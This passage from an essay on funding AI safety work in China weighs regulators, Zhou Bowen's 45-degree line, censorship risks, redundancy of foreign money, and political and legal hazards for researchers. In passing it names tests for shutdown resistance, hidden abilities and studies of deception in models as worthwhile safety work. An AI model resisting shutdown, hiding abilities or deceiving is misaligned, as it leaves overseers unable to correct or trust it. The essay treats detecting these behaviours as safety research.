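Demand for these services probably depends on regulators. Labenz reports that Chinese companies talk to the CAC, the internet regulator, every week and sometimes every day. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, some of them promised to publish frameworks for managing frontier risks, but they hadn't done so by July 2026. His best guess is that the companies and the government both see standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. A team that offers to prepare a model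 for an official standard would therefore find it easier to sell its services than one that offers its own idea of safety. But that team would have to wait for the standards committee to include the dangers the team cares about.

### Objections that depend on the work

80,000 Hours recommends work on China and AI safety to people who suit it because success could matter enormously, but it expects most of them to have little impact. To have a large impact, they would need to be in the right place when important decisions come up and have the judgement to improve them. AI would also have to matter as much as those warning about it believe, and the coordination problem would have to be solvable, but not something that would be solved without them. 80,000 Hours describes its investigation as shallow.

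The same guide warns that a safety researcher at a Chinese AI company might "simply accelerate the technology". It advises people to join only if the company's leaders already care about the risks, because changing attitudes from inside is hard.

Zhou Bowen's "45-degree line" helps sort projects by this danger. Zhou, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, said in a 2024 speech that capability and safety should rise together. Labenz found that few people in the Chinese field disputed that China was below the line. Suppose a model scores 60 for capability and 40 for safety on comparable scales. A project that repairs its training tasks and adds five points to each score leaves the gap at 20, while one that adds five points to safety alone cuts it to 15. On this measure, it is better to fund an evaluation or a study of deception than an audit of training environments, though the audit may still do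 good if every competitor would have made the same repairs anyway.

Some technical work directly targets the gap. At an event around the Shanghai conference, Chinese researchers presented a way to isolate dangerous abilities in a "mixture of experts", a model made of many parts, only a few of which process each word. According to their slides, an operator could switch off or remove the harmful parts. AE Studio and Anthropic had developed a similar method. The developer of an open-weight model would have to remove these parts before release, because anyone who downloaded the full model could turn them back on.

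It is uncertain how much harm faster progress in Chinese models would do. In an older interview with 80,000 Hours, Sihao Huang said the greatest danger of a race was reckless development, but he doubted that an average DeepMind engineer thought much about Baidu or Alibaba, since DeepMind's nearest rivals were OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is still true, a small Chinese gain would do little to speed up American companies. But DeepSeek, Z.ai and others are stronger competitors now, and a more capable open-weight model can do harm even without a race.

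Censorship raises a similar problem, because many safety methods work equally well whatever rules they are used to enforce. A technique that removes a model's knowledge of how to produce a nerve agent could also remove its knowledge of a massacre. Chinese researchers' preference for AI that obeys clear rules adds to the worry, since a model that reliably follows rules would also follow a censor's rules.

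The usual reply to the worry that safety research could help censors is that Chinese companies already have to control content and would find ways to do it without foreign help. That is mostly right for filters and refusals, which their engineers have worked on for years. It is less convincing for new ways to erase knowledge from open weights, because content filters around a chatbot can't do that. Tests for shutdown resistance or hidden abilities are much less useful to a censor. A foreign donor who wants to avoid helping censorship could therefore pay for those tests and leave work on refusals to the companies.

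The objection that outside funding is redundant is harder to answer, because so much has happened without it. China produces dozens of new safety papers a month, and it has a hub at Tsinghua and its own diplomatic counterpart to foreign safety institutes. The government has also shown it can slow its own industry. In 2023, Chinese companies with models similar to ChatGPT couldn't launch them for about six months while officials wrote the rules.

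Foreign money would add least to the kind of research that already attracts Chinese grants and doctoral students. It could add more to coordination between China and the West. 80,000 Hours guessed that, as of 2021, only around 100 people worldwide worked on this full-time. The number has probably grown since, but such work has fewer natural funders than a university laboratory. Foreign donors could add most by backing unpopular, long-term research outside established institutions. Chinese funders rarely support such research, but it is also the hardest kind to fund lawfully from abroad.

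### Objections to any foreign involvement

A foreign connection can damage good work even when nobody objects to its content. Thorbecke reports that before the official AI talks of 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. If state-linked commentators are suspicious of talks that Beijing has agreed to, they could more easily be suspicious of a professor with an American grant. Money from an American AI company could do even more damage. It would be hard to persuade someone like Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who distrusts Anthropic, to accept training that the company paid for.

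Secrecy would make this worse, because an undeclared grant looks like proof of bad intentions once someone discovers it. It could also expose the recipient to penalties under the Overseas NGO Law, while the donor is safe abroad. Supporters can lower the risk by working through a Chinese host, declaring the money, letting the Chinese researchers choose the questions, and allowing grantees to refuse publicity. 80,000 Hours advises people in this field to build a good network and avoid acting alone, because one person's mistake can harm everyone else's work.

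A purely technical subject lowers the risk but can't remove it, since an official looking for foreign influence may care more about who funded the paper than about its content.

American politics creates the same difficulty. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical and other staff on China's approach to safety. Drawing on a Politico report, Maxwell (2026) says in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia hosted. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng said American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did too.

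By the time the visit became public in November, the United States and nine allies had signed an agreement to secure the AI supply chain against China. Two Republican lawmakers had reportedly begun to investigate American companies' use of Chinese AI, and the Trump administration was considering whether to make companies disclose it. These measures concern supply chains and the use of Chinese models, not safety briefings, and Maxwell mentions no penalty for OpenAI or Concordia, so the visit is evidence that contact was still possible in a tense autumn. But one of its subjects was how countries might coordinate to slow AI down. Lee reports that Trump had called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, and a hostile politician could easily connect the visit to that claim.

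Individuals may face consequences even if their organisations don't. 80,000 Hours reports that time in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. Z.ai, Huawei and SenseTime are under American trade restrictions, so a researcher who works for one of them may later struggle to join sensitive projects in the United States. Beijing has punished people too. In 2021 it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, Europe's leading think tank on the country, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials.

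These risks fall most heavily on Chinese researchers with careers in both countries, who are also the people best able to run a shared benchmark or explain one side to the other. A funder could pay for legal advice before they accept a post, and offer a year's salary if a visa or clearance falls through. Paying a $60,000 salary would nearly double the cost of a one-year post, but if one researcher in ten needed it, it would add an average of $6,000 to each grant.
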